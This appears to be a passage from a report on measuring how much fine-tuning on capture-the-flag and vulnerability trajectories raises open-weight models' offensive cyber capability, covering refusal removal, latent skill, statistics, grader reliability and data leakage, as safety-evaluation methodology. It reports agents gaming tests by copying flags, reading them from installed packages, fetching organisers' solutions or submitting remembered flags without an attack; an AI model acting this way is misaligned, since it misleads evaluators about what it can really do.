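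Hidden hints are harder to find. In the same trajectory, the contestant begins three messages with "You're right", although the terminal's preceding reply is empty. A hint is probably missing from the published record there. Most hints would leave no such trace, because Zhuo and colleagues instruct the contestant to present them as its own thoughts. A model is then trained on text in which the right idea appears at the right moment without the hint that produced it, and no one will supply that hint in a real challenge. In the published instructions, Zhuo and colleagues also tell the contestant to use the write-up as guidance, although they describe the method as one in which it doesn't receive a write-up. A reviewer should ask to see exactly what each role received.

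CTF-Dojo's removable write-ups carry a similar risk. Two members of the team read a random 20% of the trajectories to confirm that the agent's reasoning didn't repeat or paraphrase the deleted text. They could recognise borrowed wording more easily than a borrowed idea, since an agent that goes straight to an obscure flaw may have learned where to look from the write-up, even if it describes the flaw in its own words. It is easier to prevent the flag itself from leaking. Some CTF-Dojo challenges generate a new flag for every attempt, so the agent can't copy it from a write-up or recall it from earlier training.

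Keeping only successful attempts can also fill a dataset with easy tasks. If a teacher solves a challenge with probability $p$ on each attempt, $n$ attempts produce $np$ successful trajectories on average. With twelve attempts, a challenge with $p = 3/4$ contributes nine trajectories on average, while one with $p = 1/12$ contributes one. CTF-Dojo's limit of two trajectories per challenge reduces this imbalance from 9:1 to about 2:1. The limit doesn't help when the teacher fails every attempt at a challenge. If $p$ is 0.05, all twelve attempts fail with probability $0.95^{12}$, or 54%.

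The teacher models in CTF-Dojo solved 274 of the 658 challenges. Binary exploitation, in which the player takes control of a compiled program through a flaw in it, makes up a quarter of all the challenges but only 20 of those solved, compared with 141 for cryptography. A model trained on this dataset gets little practice in binary exploitation, so a small gain in that area would be weak evidence about what an adversary with better examples could achieve. Cyber-Zero's hints should yield trajectories for more of the hard challenges, but those trajectories would be less realistic. A reviewer could find the gaps from a count of trajectories by challenge type and difficulty.

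Invented replies and missing hard tasks probably make training less effective, so testing a model trained on such data may understate the danger. Overlap between the training data and the test can overstate it, because a model can score well by recalling a solution it has seen. Zhuo and colleagues excluded the tested competitions from Cyber-Zero's write-ups and removed three overlapping challenges from CTF-Dojo. Excluding whole competitions is more cautious, since challenges from the same event may share ideas or code.

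Neither measure catches challenges that one competition adapted from another, and neither addresses what was in the models' original training data. Many of the test challenges date from 2017 to 2024, so that data may have included write-ups of them for the teacher, the model being fine-tuned, or both. Adding test challenges written after both models' training ended would show how much of the gain remains when the answers can't have been in either model's training data.

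## What training on these trajectories changes in a model

A model fine-tuned on successful trajectories learns to write what the teacher wrote at each point, and most of that text is routine. In the note.txt challenge, only one step depends on knowing that people sometimes hide text by shifting letters along the alphabet. The other steps are listing the folder, opening the file, noticing that a guess failed and submitting the flag in the right form. The training loss sums the error over every token, so the routine steps account for most of it. A higher score after training may mean that the model has learned something about security, or only that it now works better as an agent.

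The table lists five things a model could learn and how each would show up in test results. These signs are inferences from how agents work. Most studies report only the share of tasks solved.

| What the model may learn | What an evaluator would see |
|---|---|
| Using the scaffold | Fewer badly formed commands; large gains where the untrained model scored near zero; much smaller gains in a different scaffold |
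| Persisting | Fewer abandoned attempts, and more challenges solved late in an attempt |
| Recovering from errors | Fewer repeated commands, and more successes after a command has failed |
| Choosing tools | More use of specialised tools, with gains concentrated in the challenges that need them |
| Knowledge of security | Solutions to challenges that the untrained model never solves, even with many attempts and a good scaffold |

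### Gains by model size and difficulty

Zhuo and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on Cyber-Zero's 9,464 simulated trajectories. They gave each model one attempt at each of 323 challenges from three collections: InterCode CTF (high-school level), NYU CTF Bench (university level) and Cybench (professional level). The table shows the share of challenges each model solved before and after training.

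| Qwen3 model | InterCode CTF (91 challenges) | NYU CTF Bench (192) | Cybench (40) | All 323 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 41.8% → 64.8% | 1.6% → 6.3% | 5.0% → 10.0% | 13.3% → 23.2% |
| 14 billion | 60.4% → 73.6% | 2.6% → 9.9% | 12.5% → 20.0% | 20.1% → 29.1% |
| 32 billion | 65.9% → 82.4% | 4.7% → 13.5% | 5.0% → 17.5% | 22.0% → 33.4% |

After training, the smallest model did slightly better than the untrained model four times its size. That matters for a release decision because a smaller model runs on cheaper hardware, so more people can use it.

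The percentages make some of the gains look bigger than they are. The largest model went from solving 71 challenges to solving 108. Of the 37 added, 15 were high-school challenges, 17 were university and five were professional. The model still failed 166 of the 192 university challenges and 33 of the 40 professional ones.

Larger models scored higher both before and after training, but they did not always gain more. When Zhuo and colleagues trained the older Qwen2.5 models on the same data, the 7-billion-parameter version gained 6.0 points overall, the 14-billion version 10.8 and the 32-billion version 4.6. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a larger model would gain the same amount as a small one they have tested.

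### Restored function and added skill

The largest gain in the study came from the 7-billion-parameter version of SWE-agent-LM, a pair of models that other researchers had already fine-tuned for software engineering. It solved none of the 323 challenges before the security training and 16.7% after it. Zhuo and colleagues read its attempts from before the security training and found that it was failing to follow instructions. They suspect severe overfitting, meaning that its previous training had fitted it so closely to software repair that it did badly on other tasks.

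An ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size gives a rough idea of how much of SWE-agent-LM's gain was restored ability. The ordinary model rose from 10.8% to 16.8%, while SWE-agent-LM rose from zero to 16.7%. On that comparison, about 11 of those 16.7 points restored what a general model of its size could already do, and about 6 were additional. The 32-billion-parameter versions show a similar pattern, with SWE-agent-LM rising from 12.7% to 26.3% and the ordinary model from 23.2% to 27.9%.

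Anyone reporting a capability gain should therefore start from the best available version of the untrained model and check that it can operate the scaffold. Otherwise the gain may mostly measure how badly the baseline was working.

These models also help show whether harmless fine-tuning could add dangerous skill as a by-product. Software-engineering training left both versions worse at security challenges than ordinary models of the same size. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that debugging skills don't transfer to security work, which needs more exploration and different tools. Other harmless training could still add dangerous skill, depending on what it contains.

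Even among models that follow instructions, some of the gain comes from better behavior during the task. Zhuo and colleagues found that after training, the share of attempts that got stuck repeating a command fell from 46.4% to 19.2% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 17.4% to 7.4% for the 32-billion-parameter model, averaged over the three collections.

On the high-school challenges, the smallest model's loop rate fell by 24.9 percentage points and its score rose by 23.0, so escaping from loops could in principle account for the whole improvement. The largest model's loop rate fell by only 5.6 points while its score rose by 16.5. Escaping from loops could therefore explain at most about a third of its gain, even if every attempt that no longer got stuck had ended in a flag. These limits are approximate because the loop counts leave out attempts that ran over the length or step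 limit.

Something else must have improved in the larger model. Zhuo and colleagues report that the trained agents were better at reading cluttered output, particularly from decompilers, which turn a compiled program back into something like source code. The improvement could come from greater skill with tools, more knowledge of security, or both.

### More challenges, or more examples of each

To find out how much variety matters, Zhuo and colleagues trained models on 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the Cyber-Zero challenges. Training on a tenth of the challenges didn't help the 14-billion-parameter model on the high-school collection, where its score went from 60.4% to 58.2%. Training on all of them raised its score to 73.6%.

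In CTF-Dojo, Zhuo and colleagues report a similar result. A 14-billion-parameter model solved 20.1% of all the challenges before training and 19.8% after training on 100 of the paper's trajectories. Both differences come to one or two challenges, so they are poor evidence that a little training lowers a model's score. But results like these could mislead a tester before release. If fine-tuning on a small dataset brings no improvement, the tester may conclude that the model has little to gain, when ten times as much data would have raised its score considerably.

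Training on more trajectories for the same challenge also helped. The 14-billion-parameter model solved 11 of the university challenges (5.7%) when trained on one trajectory per write-up, and 19 (9.9%) when trained on three. Zhuo and colleagues suggest that a single solution may miss important decisions or follow a poor line of reasoning, while several show the model different ways to reason and recover.

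Neither experiment separates the effect of more varied challenges from the effect of more trajectories. Using a tenth of the challenges also cuts the number of trajectories to roughly a tenth, and making three trajectories per write-up roughly triples that number. A clearer test would keep the total fixed, for example by comparing 3,000 trajectories from 3,000 challenges with 3,000 from 1,000 challenges. An adversary would want to know the result, since writing more trajectories for old challenges is easier than finding new challenges.

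As the range of training challenges grew, scores rose less on the professional collection than on the high-school one. Zhuo and colleagues think complex challenges may need more sophisticated reasoning than unverified synthetic trajectories can convey. That is plausible, but the professional collection has only 40 challenges, so each is worth 2.5 points. In the main results, the largest model also gained more points on the professional collection than on the university one. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that synthetic data can't help with professional work.

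### 486 executed trajectories against 9,464 simulated ones

The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 31.9% of the 323 challenges after training on 486 CTF-Dojo trajectories and 33.4% after training on 9,464 from Cyber-Zero, a difference of about five challenges. The CTF-Dojo version did slightly better on the high-school challenges (83.5% against 82.4%), worse on the university ones (10.4% against 13.5%) and equally well on the professional ones.

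Results from the smaller models suggest that one trajectory from working software (CTF-Dojo) is not consistently worth twenty simulated ones (Cyber-Zero). The 14-billion-parameter model reached 25.7% with CTF-Dojo and 29.1% with Cyber-Zero, and the 8-billion-parameter model reached 18.9% and 23.2%. CTF-Dojo produced nearly nine-tenths of Cyber-Zero's gain in the largest model but less than three-fifths in the smallest.

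The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of running commands for real, because the two projects also used different teacher models, training challenges and hints. Cyber-Zero's tests also allowed one attempt per challenge with randomness turned off, while CTF-Dojo's sampled three attempts.

It is also unclear how many of the 9,464 simulated trajectories were needed. If the benefit levelled off after the first few thousand, the rest would make Cyber-Zero look inefficient, but that would not be evidence about simulation itself.

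Cyber-Zero's smallest training set is closer in size to CTF-Dojo's. It uses a tenth of the challenges, which should supply roughly 950 trajectories, and the 14-billion-parameter model trained on it scored 58.2% on the high-school collection. The same model scored 71.4% when trained on 486 trajectories from CTF-Dojo. This is stronger evidence for real execution than the headline figures are, though the other differences remain. A conclusive test would use the same challenges, teacher and number of trajectories, and vary only whether a computer runs the commands or a model simulates their output.

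Zhuo and colleagues also trained the largest model separately on the trajectories from each CTF-Dojo teacher. It scored 29.4% after training on Qwen3-Coder's trajectories, 31.3% after training on DeepSeek-V3's and 31.9% after training on both. The combined set also contained more examples, so the small advantage may not come from having two teachers. The largest model's score rose almost linearly as they added trajectories, up to all 486. It showed no sign of levelling off, but we don't know how much further it would rise with more trajectories.

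### Newer models and flaws in real software

Qwen3 and the capture-the-flag collections were suitable choices in 2025. Studies from August and September 2026 train newer open-weight models and test them on flaws in real programs.

*CyberForge* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) created its training tasks by having language models insert flaws into working C and C++ projects. Each altered program still had to pass the project's own tests, and an input had to trigger the flaw in the altered version but not in the original. This produced 1,034 flaws in 80 projects. Unlike a dataset built from past vulnerabilities, one made this way isn't limited by the number of real flaws that have been publicly disclosed.

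They then collected successful trajectories from two teachers, the open-weight Gemma 4 31B and the stronger, closed GPT-5.4-mini. They trained three Gemma 4 models on each teacher's trajectories and tested whether the models could repair flaws. SEC-bench, the main test, has 150 cases in C and C++. PatchEval covers Go, JavaScript and Python, none of which appeared in the training data.

| Model and test | Untrained | Taught by Gemma 4 31B | Taught by GPT-5.4-mini |
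|---|---|---|---|
| E4B (the smallest), SEC-bench | 6.0% | 10.7% | 9.3% |
| E4B, PatchEval | 2.6% | 5.2% | 9.1% |
| 12B, SEC-bench | 8.7% | 16.0% | 16.7% |
| 12B, PatchEval | 3.9% | 6.1% | 12.8% |
| 31B, SEC-bench | 58.0% | 64.7% | 72.7% |
| 31B, PatchEval | 12.2% | 12.4% | 14.8% |

The PatchEval figures use its stricter measure. On SEC-bench, training brought the 31-billion-parameter model almost level with its teacher, GPT-5.4-mini, which scored 74.0%. The 12-billion-parameter model reached only 16.7% after training with the same teacher. Good demonstrations helped every model, but on SEC-bench they did not make up for a weak starting point.

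Repairing flaws is defensive work. It overlaps with attack because both require understanding how a flaw arises, but a higher repair score doesn't mean the model has improved as much at exploiting flaws.

CyberGym tests a skill closer to attack. Given a program's code and a description of a known flaw, an agent must produce an input that crashes the unrepaired version but not the repaired one. In *CyberFactory*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 3.5, a model with 397 billion parameters, on trajectories for this kind of task, together with examples of repairing flaws and answering security questions. With an hour allowed per task, the model's CyberGym score rose from 29.6% to 58.1%, above two larger open-weight models, Kimi K2.7 (51.7%) and GLM 5.2 (43.3%). The training ran on 256 processors, so the result is better evidence of what a well-resourced adversary could do than of what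 someone with one machine could do.

*Feyospace-v1* (Li, W et al., 2026) reports that a seven-person team trained three Qwen models on 164,269 trajectories, raising the models' CyberGym scores by 41.5, 8.7 and 21.0 percentage points. The paper prints the average gain as "23.76%", but this figure is in percentage points, not a relative increase.

These gains make it unsafe to assume that another recent model, even a large one, would gain as little on cyber tests as gpt-oss did.

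### How much of the gain was latent

A capability is latent if the model already has it before fine-tuning but seldom uses it successfully. Suppose a model solves a challenge on 1% of attempts, and fine-tuning raises that to 10%. Its chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts rises from 5% to 41%, which looks like a new skill. In 500 attempts, the chance exceeds 99% with or without fine-tuning, so an adversary who could make that many attempts already had the capability.

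Stronger evidence of a new capability would be a challenge that the trained model solves but the untrained model fails in hundreds of attempts, even with clear instructions and a scaffold it can operate. The untrained model might still succeed once in a million attempts, so whether the capability is new in practice depends on how many attempts an adversary can make.

Zhuo and colleagues allowed up to five attempts per challenge. On the university challenges, the trained 14-billion-parameter model solved 7.7% with one attempt and 9.6% with two, while the untrained model solved 2.0% and 3.0%. The trained model stayed ahead through all five attempts. A few retries therefore would not have matched the training, but five attempts are far too few to show that the solutions the untrained model missed weren't already latent in it.

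Much of the gain on the high-school challenges probably came from ability the model already had. Training raised the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score by 16.5 points. On part of the same collection, Wei and colleagues raised the score of a different model of the same size by more than 20 points using only retries and advice the model wrote for itself. The models and test sets differ, but if repeated attempts can produce an improvement that large, the improvement doesn't require new knowledge.

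The results on the university challenges, however, suggest that the trained 32-billion-parameter model did more than imitate its teacher, DeepSeek-V3. It solved 13.5% of them, while DeepSeek-V3 solved only 6.2%. One explanation is that the simulated terminal had human write-ups and gave hints from them, so the trajectories contained solutions that DeepSeek-V3 couldn't have found alone. Another is that the trained model had been trained with the scaffold and DeepSeek-V3 hadn't. On the professional challenges, the trained model remained well behind its teacher, at 17.5% against 27.5%.

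CyberForge allows a more controlled comparison. Lbath and colleagues trained Gemma 4 31B on its own successful repairs, so the data contained only solutions the model could already find. Its SEC-bench score still rose by 6.7 points, or ten more repairs out of 150. Training on GPT-5.4-mini's trajectories instead raised the score by 14.7 points, or 22 repairs. The model could therefore get nearly half of the larger gain without an outside teacher.

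The other 12 repairs might reflect knowledge that came from GPT-5.4-mini, or latent skill that clearer demonstrations brought out and that more rounds of self-training could also have reached. The PatchEval results are slight evidence for the first explanation. In the unfamiliar languages, the model improved by only 0.2 points when it learned from its own successes, compared with 2.6 points when it learned from the stronger teacher.

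Yang and colleagues make the strongest claim, that their trajectories contribute "substantially beyond the capability already present in the base checkpoint", meaning Qwen 3.5 before fine-tuning. Their main comparison can't establish this because it measures what the base model did in one attempt, not everything it could do.

Another of their experiments shows why that matters. To produce the training data, they gave the teacher, GLM 5.2, written instructions to inspect the target, explore possible inputs, check the evidence and revise its approach. The share of its trajectories that included the exploration step rose from about 4% to nearly all, and its score rose from 43.3% to 46.5% even though it had 15 minutes per task instead of an hour. Instructions alone therefore brought out some latent capability.

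The trained Qwen model follows a similar procedure without being told to. If Yang and colleagues had also given the instructions to the untrained Qwen model, they could have seen how much of the 28.5-point gain came from following them. They acknowledge that they can't tell from the overall result which part of their method caused it. The score also depends on how the scaffold handles a long history. The trained model scored 58.1% when the history was condensed their way and 52.1% when it was kept in full.

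Instructions alone probably wouldn't have produced the whole gain. GLM 5.2 improved by only 3.2 points with the procedure, though it also had less time, and the trained Qwen model finished well above its teacher. Still, some training tasks came from public records of flaws in open-source software, and CyberGym also uses known flaws in such software. The claim of new capability therefore depends on how well the researchers kept CyberGym's flaws out of the training tasks.

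These experiments show that some of the gain was already latent in the untrained model and suggest that some of it was not. None of them gave the untrained model enough attempts, with enough help, to measure how much was latent.

The boundary can also move as training continues, because learning from demonstrations can help a model achieve its first successes, which reinforcement learning can then reward. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) uses this approach to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to turn limited access to a Linux computer into full control. The model first learns from trajectories generated by DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight teacher.

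A modest gain from supervised fine-tuning could make a much larger gain possible through later reinforcement learning. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of eight attempts has a 0.8% chance of containing a success, so reinforcement learning would have almost nothing to reward. If demonstrations raise the success rate to one in 20, the chance rises to 34%. Cyber-Zero and CTF-Dojo both stopped after supervised fine-tuning, so their scores don't measure what an adversary could reach by continuing with reinforcement learning.

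## Measuring the gain in capability

To measure how much capability fine-tuning added, a reviewer needs to compare the fine-tuned model's score with the scores of three other versions of the model on the same test.

| Version | What the change from the row above isolates |
|---|---|
| Original model, as its developer would release it | (starting point) |
| Original model with refusals removed | Ability that the refusals were hiding |
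| That second version after fine-tuning for the dangerous task | Ability that training added or made usable |
| Stronger reference model that doesn't refuse | The distance that remains |

Suppose the four versions solve 10%, 30%, 42% and 60% of a test. Removing refusals adds 20 points and fine-tuning adds 12. Someone who tested only the original and the fine-tuned model would attribute all 32 points to fine-tuning. This mistake could easily have happened with gpt-oss, whose released version scored about zero on long biology questions because it always refused. If a model never refuses, as was the case for gpt-oss in cybersecurity, the first two versions should score about the same. Counting refusals in the logs is an easy way to confirm that a model never refuses.

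If the budget allows, a fifth version is useful, in which the same model is trained on its own successful trajectories. Lbath and colleagues used this control with Gemma 4, and self-training gave nearly half the improvement that a stronger teacher gave.

All the versions need the same scaffold, tools, number of attempts and limit on each attempt. The type of limit also matters, because a spending limit gives an expensive model fewer rounds of commands than a cheap one. Zhuo and colleagues therefore replaced their scaffold's limit of $3 per challenge with a limit of 40 rounds.

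Using the same scaffold for both models can still favour the fine-tuned model, because it was trained on the scaffold's format. If the reference model handles the scaffold badly, it will score too low, and the fine-tuned model will seem to have caught up more than it has. The comparison is worth repeating with each model in its best available scaffold.

Broken challenges are another reason to run every version afresh instead of copying scores from other papers, because those scores may cover different sets of challenges. Zhuo and colleagues dropped 17 challenges that they couldn't get working, which left 192 in the university collection. Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, kept 180 from the same collection.

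### One result, three figures

Zhuo and colleagues' largest Qwen3 model, with 32 billion parameters, makes a good worked example. The counts below follow from their published percentages.

| Collection | Solved before | Solved after | Absolute gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-school (91 challenges) | 60 | 75 | 16.5 points | 25% |
| University (192) | 9 | 26 | 8.9 points | 189% |
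| Professional (40) | 2 | 7 | 12.5 points | 250% |
| All (323) | 71 | 108 | 11.5 points | 52% |

The absolute gain is the score after training minus the score before. The relative gain is the absolute gain divided by the score before training, so it becomes very large when the model starts near zero. The professional result, which comes from five challenges, has the highest relative gain in the table.

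To say how far the model has moved towards a more capable one, evaluators use the gap recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{s_{\text{after}}-s_{\text{before}}}{s_{\text{reference}}-s_{\text{before}}}.$$

Training raised the share of the 323 challenges that the Qwen3 model solved from 22.0% to 33.4%, a gain of 11.4 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 37.2% in the same scaffold, so training closed 75% of the original 15.2-point gap between the two models. It closed 54% of the gap to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 43.3%. The trained model overtook its teacher, DeepSeek-V3, which solved 30.3%, so the gain was about 137% of the original gap between them.

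These figures all describe the same 37 extra challenges. A developer could make the training look harmless by picking a very strong reference, or make the result look striking by picking a weak one. The figure also becomes unstable when the reference is barely better than the starting model, because the denominator is close to zero. A reviewer should therefore choose the reference before seeing the results and also ask for the raw counts.

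Zhuo and colleagues don't report results for a version with refusals removed, so the calculation starts from the original model. If that model declined some of the challenges, part of the gain comes from removing refusals. Experience with gpt-oss suggests that this part is small, but the same may not be true of Qwen3.

### How much of the gain could be chance

On the professional collection, the two versions made 80 attempts between them and solved nine challenges, two before training and seven after. If training had made no difference, those nine successes would have fallen at random among the 80 attempts. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that they would then split at least as unevenly as two and seven:

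$$p=2\sum_{i=0}^{2}\frac{\binom{40}{i}\binom{40}{9-i}}{\binom{80}{9}}\approx 0.15.$$

Chance alone would produce a split like this about 15% of the time, so the 40 professional challenges are weak evidence by themselves. The same test on all 323 challenges gives a probability below 0.2%.

Fisher's test treats the two sets of attempts as independent, although both versions tried the same challenges. A paired test accounts for this by counting only the challenges that one version solved and the other failed. The reviewer needs the result for each challenge to run a paired test, but the published totals don't include those results.

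The totals still limit the possible results of the paired test. If the trained model solved the two professional challenges that the original solved and five more, the test gives a probability of $2\times(1/2)^5$, or about 0.06. If it failed both of those and solved seven others, the probability is 0.18. Even the lower value is above the customary threshold of 0.05. On the full set of 323 challenges, the probability is below 0.001 however the solved challenges overlap. The overall gain is therefore very unlikely to be luck, but the evidence is too weak to say with confidence that it extends to professional challenges.

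Results for each challenge also narrow the estimate of how big the gain is. Let $d_i$ be 1 if only the trained model solved challenge $i$, $-1$ if only the original did, and 0 otherwise. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard error of the average difference over $n$ challenges as

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_i (d_i-\bar d)^2}.$$

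For the Qwen3 model, the standard error of the gain is between 1.8 and 2.9 points with pairing, depending on the overlap, and 3.5 points without it. An approximate 95% interval extends about two standard errors to each side of the 11.5-point gain, so it runs from 5 to 18 points without pairing. With pairing, it would run from 8 to 15 at best and from 6 to 17 at worst. If a reviewer had set ten points as the largest acceptable gain, none of these intervals would show whether the model was within that limit, because they all include values above and below ten.

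*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing paired differences and their standard errors along with the scores. The usual standard errors may still be too small, because challenges from one competition can share an author or a trick, so ten of them provide less information than ten unrelated ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models understate the standard error by 40 to 60%. The true standard error would then be 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported one.

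None of these formulas accounts for variation between training runs. A second run on the same data in a different order would produce a slightly different model with a different score. It takes at least two or three runs to see how much the score varies.

### Scores from repeated attempts

Evaluators don't know an agent's true chance $p$ of solving a challenge, so they can't calculate pass@k directly as $1-(1-p)^k$. They estimate it from a number of recorded attempts. With $n$ attempts at a challenge, of which $c$ succeeded, the usual estimate is

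$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

averaged over all the challenges. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain only failures. Suppose an agent succeeds in 3 of 12 attempts. There are 792 ways to choose five of the twelve, and 126 of them contain no success, so pass@5 is 84%. Putting $p=3/12$ into the simpler formula gives 76%, and that shortcut comes out too low on average.

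A single-attempt score can't predict pass@k. A model that always solves half of the challenges and never solves the rest scores 50% with one attempt, and so does a model that has an even chance on every challenge. With five attempts, the first still scores 50%, but the second scores 97%. Fine-tuning can move a model towards the first pattern by making its attempts less varied, so a reviewer needs the scores of every version at several values of $k$.

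Published tests allow very different numbers of attempts. Wei and colleagues list 3 for the original tests on the professional collection, 5 for the university collection, 10 for the UK and US governments' test of OpenAI's o1, 12 for OpenAI's own test of o3 and 30 for Anthropic's test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An agent that succeeds on one attempt in ten would score 27% with 3 attempts and 96% with 30.

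The right value of k depends on what the adversary could do. Repeated attempts are realistic even against a target that keeps state, if there are many identical targets and the adversary doesn't mind which one they compromise. The adversary must also be able to recognise a success. Someone who gets ten different laboratory procedures from a model may be unable to tell which one is right without trying them all, so the single-attempt score describes their position better than pass@10.

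Tests that give each model the same number of attempts don't account for differences in cost. In Zhuo and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's successful attempts cost $44.44 for about 140 flags, or roughly 32 cents each. The trained Qwen3 model's cost $0.59 for 108 flags, or about half a cent each. These figures leave out failed attempts and use the cheapest hosting prices. Still, an adversary with a fixed budget could make many more attempts with the smaller model.

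### Answers that reach the model before the test

A model may have learned a challenge's solution in training, or it may find the solution online during the test. Either can raise its score without making it more skilled.

Lee and colleagues looked for such effects by entering agents in five live competitions in 2025, before any write-ups existed. They ran three commercial models in two scaffolds, with three attempts per challenge. The agents solved 6.3% of the live challenges and 14.4% of those in the university collection, which dates from 2017 to 2023. The two sets appear about equally hard on a popular rating of competitions, but Lee and colleagues call that rating coarse and don't claim to have separated the effect of memory from that of difficulty.

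They also told two of the models to ignore any prior knowledge of a challenge and rely on their own reasoning. The number of solved challenges fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. The instruction may have blocked recall of the challenges, but it could also have made the models less likely to use legitimate knowledge. A difference of 14 is also not far outside what chance could produce.

The evidence that agents look up answers is stronger because it comes directly from the logs. Giving one scaffold a web search tool raised its score from 12.6% to 24.1%. Lee and colleagues found 71 cases of cheating in the logs. The agent copied the flag in 63 of them and followed a write-up in the other 8. In one case, the agent installed the software package that contains the collection and read the flag from it.

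The effect of a leak on the measured gain depends on where it occurred. If the original model had already memorised many of the solutions, its score is inflated and fine-tuning has less room to improve it, so the gain may look too small. If the fine-tuning data contained the solutions, only the fine-tuned model benefits and the gain looks too large. A teacher model can introduce this second kind of leak without anybody noticing, by including a memorised solution in its trajectories.

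Leaks may distort comparisons between models less than they distort the scores themselves. The three models ranked in the same order on the live challenges as on the old ones, but with only three models, that would happen by chance one time in six. It is safer to add challenges published after every model involved, including the teacher, was trained, and to check whether the gain is about as large on those.

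### What a captured flag proves

An agent can submit a correct flag without carrying out an attack. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined the records of 1,435 attempts at 240 challenges by six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5. The agents recovered 1,056 flags, 72.9% of them by carrying out an attack. They worked out another 10.9% in their reasoning without running anything, and human reviewers confirmed the derivations. For instance, a capable model could solve the note.txt challenge by shifting the letters in its reasoning.

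The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support. In most of these cases, the challenge exposed its flag. Milner and colleagues count 151 such cases, and 17 in which the agent remembered the flag or looked it up.

In one attempt, DeepSeek V4 Pro needed to download a program from a server that no longer existed. Its output described the challenge as well known, and it submitted the correct flag anyway. In another, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the website it was supposed to attack, so it got the solution from the organisers' public repository. An ordinary success count would record both challenges as solved.

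Counting only flags supported by an executed attack lowered each model's score by 17.4% to 22.6%. It also changed the ranking of the models, by an amount that varied widely between collections. A ranking of six models is unstable, so the changes in order are weaker evidence than the drop in scores.

The study is relevant to the Qwen3 example because the professional collection there is Cybench, which had the highest share of unsupported flags, at 31.0%. Nobody has published a similar check of Zhuo and colleagues' results, but we can estimate how such a check might change them. If 16.2% of the flags were unsupported both before and after training, the gain would shrink from 37 challenges to 31. If 16.2% of the trained model's flags were unsupported but none of the original model's were, the gain would shrink to about 20.

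Searching the logs for suspicious commands doesn't reliably show whether an attack supported a captured flag. A simple keyword detector marked 28.2% of the supported flags and 29.0% of the unsupported ones, so it barely distinguished them. The same command may be sensible analysis in one challenge and give the answer away in another. Milner and colleagues instead had two language models judge whole trajectories, and security researchers rechecked a sample of 92. The researchers agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that a solution was genuine and 86.7% of the verdicts that the agent hadn't demonstrated an attack. When a gain amounts to a few dozen challenges, someone can read all of the new solutions.

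### Grading answers that have no flag

Tests in biology and chemistry often ask for long written answers, and someone has to judge whether pages of plausible text are correct. Experts are slow and expensive, so evaluators often use automatic graders. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) tested two of these graders on chemistry answers in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*.

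The first grader is a keyword rubric that counts how many technical terms from a list appear in the answer. The list comes from a strong model's answers. The second grader uses a language model to compare each part of the answer with reference answers for accuracy, detail and whether the steps make sense together. The reference answers don't have to be perfect, because they only provide a fixed point for comparison.

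Kaunismaa and colleagues had a model insert realistic mistakes into good answers and checked whether the scores fell. The keyword rubric caught 10.5% of the mistakes, and the comparison with reference answers caught 50.9%. The rubric's low detection rate is a serious weakness, since one wrong detail can make a whole procedure useless.

Human experts also judged which answer in each of 120 pairs would be more effective. The comparison grader agreed with them 88% of the time, and the keyword rubric agreed 75% of the time. The rubric did barely better than always choosing the longer answer, which would have agreed with the experts 72% of the time.

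Kaunismaa and colleagues also graded published, expert-vetted procedures for harmless chemistry. On the keyword rubric, the procedures scored far below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers and about level with those of a much weaker open-weight model. The comparison grader ranked them first. Answers apparently score higher on the rubric when they resemble a strong model's writing. This is a particular problem when the training data comes from a strong model, because fine-tuning could teach the vocabulary without teaching the chemistry.

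The choice of grader changed the main result considerably. In a chemistry test, training an open-weight model on harmless outputs closed about 40% of the gap to a stronger model when scored by the comparison grader, and 61.5% when scored with the keyword rubric.

A little algebra shows how grading errors affect a measured gain. Suppose a grader accepts a share $a$ of correct answers and a share $b$ of wrong ones. If a model's true rate of correct answers is $t$, the grader reports

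$$q=at+b(1-t).$$

When training raises $t$ but doesn't change $a$ or $b$, the reported gain is $(a-b)$ times the real one. With $a=0.9$ and $b=0.4$, a real improvement from 20% to 40% appears as a rise from 50% to 60%, which is half the real gain.

Training may also make wrong answers more convincing, which raises $b$. If the true rate stays at 20% while $b$ goes from 0.4 to 0.6, the reported score rises from 50% to 66%. Checking the grader on only the original model's answers wouldn't reveal this. Experts need to mark a sample of answers from each version, without knowing which version wrote each answer, so that the reviewer can estimate $a$ and $b$ for each version.

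Even expert marking can't show whether an answer would help anybody do the work, which is a matter for trials with people.

### When training seems to add nothing

A developer who fine-tunes a model and finds no gain may have trained it poorly, so the result doesn't show that the model has no dangerous capability to gain. Zhuo and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gained 13 points on the high-school collection when trained on the full set of trajectories, but its score fell when they used single-pass trajectories or only a tenth of the challenges. A team that tried only one of those weaker methods would have reported that fine-tuning didn't help.

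The test can also be too small or too hard to detect an improvement. If a fine-tuned model solves none of 40 challenges, its true success rate could still be as high as 7% at 95% confidence. A group that can repeat its attempts would find even that rate useful.

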